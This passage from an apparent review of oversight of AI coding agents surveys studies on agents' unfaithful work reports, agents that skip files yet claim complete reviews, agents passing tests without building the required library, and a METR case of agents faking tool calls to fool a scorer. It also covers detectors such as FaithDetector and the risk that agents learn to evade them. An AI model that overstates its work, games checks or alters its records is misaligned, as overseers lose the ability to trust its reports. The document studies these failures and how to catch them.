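The agent couldn't change these tests, but they ran the library through a demo that the agent controlled. A hidden audit that used the same demo would also have accepted the work. Tests that used someone else's demo would have exposed the missing parts, and the researchers wrote such demos to score the runs that had no demo. These demos add some uncertainty to the scores. Correcting a fault in one of them lowered a GPT run's score from 170 to 148.

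The study covers one task with three runs per setting, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The warning may have helped Claude, though three runs are too few to be sure. Naming the failing tests helped the agents pass the tests, but it didn't lead them to build the parts of the task that the tests didn't cover.

*SEIS* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that rewrote an inference engine, the software that runs a language model. One engine skipped about 39% of the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can produce. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed from the original's by only 1.36 percentage points, and the researchers found the omission only when they audited the engine. An engine could also pass a check that timed the same prompt repeatedly, yet hang on a series of different requests. After the researchers added a check for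 this, an agent encountered the fault and fixed it.

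## What can overseers rely on without an external oracle?

The GPT agent in the data-table experiment correctly reported that all 222 tests passed, but it had built no library. People who delegate programming often see little more than a report like this. How far they can rely on it depends partly on why such reports are misleading.

Suppose an agent reports that its meeting-room function works, but the function returns 2 for two back-to-back meetings. The agent may have misread the rule about end times, in which case it doesn't know that the program is wrong, and its own test for this case passes. It may never have tried back-to-back meetings. Or it may have seen a test fail on them and left this out of the report. (An agent "knows" something in this sense if the evidence is in its own records.)

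The overseer reads the same sentence whether the agent skipped a check, ignored a failure, or misread the task. The log of the agent's commands usually shows the first two, but finding a misreading requires information from outside the agent's own work.

### Comparing reports with records

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions that developers had chosen to log in public repositories. One researcher checked each report against the conversation and commands that preceded it, and another verified the result. The team called a claim unfaithful if this record contradicted it or if it went further than the record supported. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

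To see what agents get wrong, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fit more than one category in the table.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", though some of the page's controls still lacked the new menu |
| misreported observation | 13.3% | "All clean", when the output showed only that a check had run |
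| faulty explanation | 12.4% | a firm diagnosis of silent audio without a test that isolated the cause |
| misattributed evidence | 8.3% | a fix "deployed and healthy", though the health check concerned the previous version |

Agents rarely misstated what they had done or when, doing so in only 13 of the 339 claims. In many of the overstated successes, the edits and passing tests were real but didn't establish what the agent claimed. One agent tested the start-up of a plugin with a stand-in for the real application. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it, a failure an overseer would have missed by checking only whether the agent had run a test.

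These proportions may not hold for the 435 sampled reports, because a claim entered the second set only if a user noticed a problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) has the same limitation. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems in its 20,574 real sessions, but the study counts a problem only where a developer objected, so it leaves out false claims that everybody believed.

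Much of this checking can be automatic. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the agent's records. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. Its macro-F1, which reflects both missed and wrongly flagged claims and gives the faithful and unfaithful classes equal weight, was 93.06%. The same model scored 80.42% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, mainly because it missed 40% of them.

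The published rates imply that about a fifth of all claims were unfaithful, compared with 3.3% of those FaithDetector let through. That would make it a useful filter, although the researchers point out that their labels may share some of its errors. They also warn that agents trained to satisfy such a detector may learn to evade it.

FaithDetector checks the report, however, and a faithful report can describe a faulty program. If the agent writes "the function passes all eight of its tests", the records support this even when one of the tests wrongly expects 2 rooms. An unfaithful report can also describe sound work. One agent created four to-do files correctly but reported that the number of pending ones had risen to 14, when it was 10.

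### Reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents admit when they haven't done work. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. The researchers kept each collection small enough to fit in every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and planted one to four defects in it.

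A file counted as covered if the agent's tools had displayed at least one line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
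| covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

An admission of incomplete work is therefore informative, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that the work is complete. At most 37% of the reviews that admitted no gap covered every file, compared with 32% of all reviews. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the same family, more capable models were no more honest about gaps. Requiring agents to share the work among subagents increased coverage, but agents still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

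OverclaimBench measures coverage, so it can't show how well agents judge whether a program is correct. An agent can open every file and still miss a fault, as the first row shows. Part of that 32.4% is due to the generous standard, which lets an agent "cover" a file without reading the line that matters. When all the evidence for a defect had appeared in an agent's context, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time. The high rates of skipped files are also partly due to the benchmark's design. The researchers chose large collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined most of the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus.

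The method is probably more useful to overseers than the exact rates, because anyone with the log can list the files an agent opened, even without knowing what is wrong with any of them.

It is harder to tell whether an agent is concealing something. The false claims in OverclaimBench contradict the agent's own records, but Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent, and an agent may lose track of what it has read. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful and score honest accounts of partial work lower, but they didn't test this. They also cite a clearer case, reported by the evaluation group METR, in which agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, so a log is good evidence only if the agent can't alter it.

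### What human reviewers add

A human reviewer can supply outside information. For example, someone who books rooms will know that back-to-back meetings can share one, even if the request doesn't say so. But few experiments have measured how many faults people catch in code written by models, and the most direct one is already old.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise model-written code. The critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, mostly by throwing out bad criticism.

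An AI review can also take up people's time without helping them find severe problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code with or without a ChatGPT review as a starting point. Those who had one found no more of the severe problems and saved no time, because they had to interpret its comments and check them against the code.

Review agents have improved a lot since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests them on bugs that people confirmed and fixed in real projects, each traced back to the change that introduced it. With five comments per change, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The second figure is more interesting because any human reviewers had missed those bugs. The collection includes only bugs that somebody eventually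 noticed, so it can't show how many would get past both the agent and the people. Agents had more trouble with bugs that require reasoning across distant parts of the code.

People also disagree about what counts as a correct patch. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had three people rate 115 patches for 48 bugs, and they were unanimous on 70.4%. Agreement was low when the raters worked independently and rose when they used the same written criteria. When a model applied criteria that a model had drafted and a person had refined, its verdicts agreed well with the unanimous ones. If that holds more widely, reviewers may make better use of their time by deciding what a correct patch must do than by reading each patch from scratch.

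Review time matters because agents produce so much code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The review load rose in proportion, and AI review largely replaced human review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of the reviewers surveyed had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects.

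Two other measurements give a rough idea of how much AI could add to reviewers' work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If both figures applied to a team whose agents wrote all its code, the number of rounds would rise by a factor of 1.4 × 1.118, or nearly 1.6. This is only an illustration, since the figures come from different settings and engineers may use AI most in weeks when they have more to do.

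AI tools haven't obviously made reviewing faster. In a survey for *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent users reported that AI didn't reduce the time they spent on reviews. In a randomised trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers saw an AI-written patch for each problem they pointed out. Total time in review rose by 3.0%, which could be due to chance. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches too. The trial ran in late 2024, so better patches might now save time.

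The research group Epoch AI has tried a more demanding human check, grading models by the standards it applies to its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks the group does regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a later round that included newer models, in which none of the six met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work. Most of the tasks aren't programming, so the scores don't carry over directly to coding agents, but the 17-point gap suggests that careful human grading picks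 up differences that automatic scores miss. Hong and colleagues note that this grading takes more work than most benchmarks do, which makes it hard to apply to every change an agent submits.

### With a full oracle, a partial one or none

How much overseers should delegate to an agent depends mainly on how much of the judgement comes from outside the agent. The table gives a reasonable division of work for three situations, based on the evidence on each kind of check. No experiment has tested this division as a whole.

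| External oracle | What an agent can do | Evidence to demand | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| full: it can judge the output for any legal input | write, test and revise the program with little supervision | results from a run that the overseer controls, on inputs the agent didn't choose | untested inputs, and qualities the oracle doesn't judge |
| partial: it covers some inputs or requirements | the same work, but a person decides whether to accept the rest | the outside results, plus a list of requirements that only the agent has checked | behaviour that only the agent's own tests cover |
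| none: there is only the request | drafts, changes that are easy to undo, and searches for faults | the log, a few concrete inputs with their outputs, and open questions about the request | whether the agent understood the request |

A full oracle exists when, for example, a new program must behave exactly like an old one that the customer trusts. The overseer can then judge the program's outputs without reading its code, but still has to choose realistic inputs and check that the run uses the version the agent delivered. If the agent will revise the program many times, a hidden audit that returns only a verdict gives the agent less information to tailor its work to. Someone also has to inspect whatever the oracle doesn't check, which in the data-table experiment was the library itself.

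Most work on existing software falls in the middle row. A project's regression tests can show that a change hasn't broken certain old behaviour, but usually nothing external covers the new behaviour. Sion and April propose that a person approve a "verification contract" before any code exists. The contract lists what someone must demonstrate for each requirement, and how. After the work, a report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified.

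For the meeting-room function, the contract might require that back-to-back meetings share a room and name last month's real bookings as the evidence. If none of those bookings runs past midnight, the report would list that case as not verified. Sion and April avoid a single trust score because nobody knows how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number. They haven't yet tested whether the report helps people make better decisions.

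Their experiment shows why a person should see more than a verdict. Tests that a new session wrote, first from the specification and then with the program in view, would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, even after correction for the defect in the researchers' software. Yet only 0.7% of those tests were wrong. The agents could reject a test that contradicted the specification, and none broke a correct program to satisfy a bad test. If a report lists the tests that the agent disputes and its reasons, a person can settle each dispute quickly.

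The system in Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) labels its own patches cautiously. A model reads a bug report and writes tests that should fail until the bug is fixed. The system keeps a test only if it fails on the unpatched code, and it tries to discard tests that fail for an unrelated reason, such as a typing error in the test. A patch that passes all the remaining tests without breaking anything is labeled "promising", never "resolved". Only the hidden tests, which the system runs once at the end, can establish that a patch resolves the issue. If no test qualifies, the system caps the patch's score at 0.9 out of 1 and adds a note that the fix is unverified.

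The unpatched code provides modest outside evidence because the agent didn't write it. A test that fails on that code is probably related to the bug, but the test's expected output still comes from the model. Suppose the old meeting-room function crashes on back-to-back meetings, and the agent writes a test that expects 2 rooms. The system keeps the test because it fails on the old code, then labels a patch that returns 2 "promising", whether or not 2 is correct.

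With GPT-5.5, the full system solved 34 of 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29 when its algorithms were switched off. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference. Sengupta's main results include the number of tasks solved but not the share of patches labeled promising that were correct, which an overseer would need to know before relying on the label.

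A team can measure how reliable its own checks are by running them on past tasks whose outcome it knows. The formula for accepted programs then gives the chance that a newly accepted program is correct, if the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones. An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for such a record. In the triage calculation for SWE-bench Pro, merging only the highly rated patches was not much better than merging all of them.

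Without an external oracle, a second model can still find faults that are visible in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this on only five faulty functions per experiment, without giving the reviewer a specification. Claude found every textbook mistake, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% when the fault depended on business knowledge that wasn't in the code. One function calculated intermediate rates by the wrong method, but all five AI reviews questioned an assumption about sorting instead and concluded that the function was correct.

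A person who knows the business could have settled that case with a single worked example. An agent can show the user a few inputs with its program's outputs, instead of a count of passing tests. A user who sees that the program outputs "2 rooms" for meetings from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 can object without reading any code. But the agent has to choose that input, and it has little reason to do so if it has never considered the other reading of the rule.
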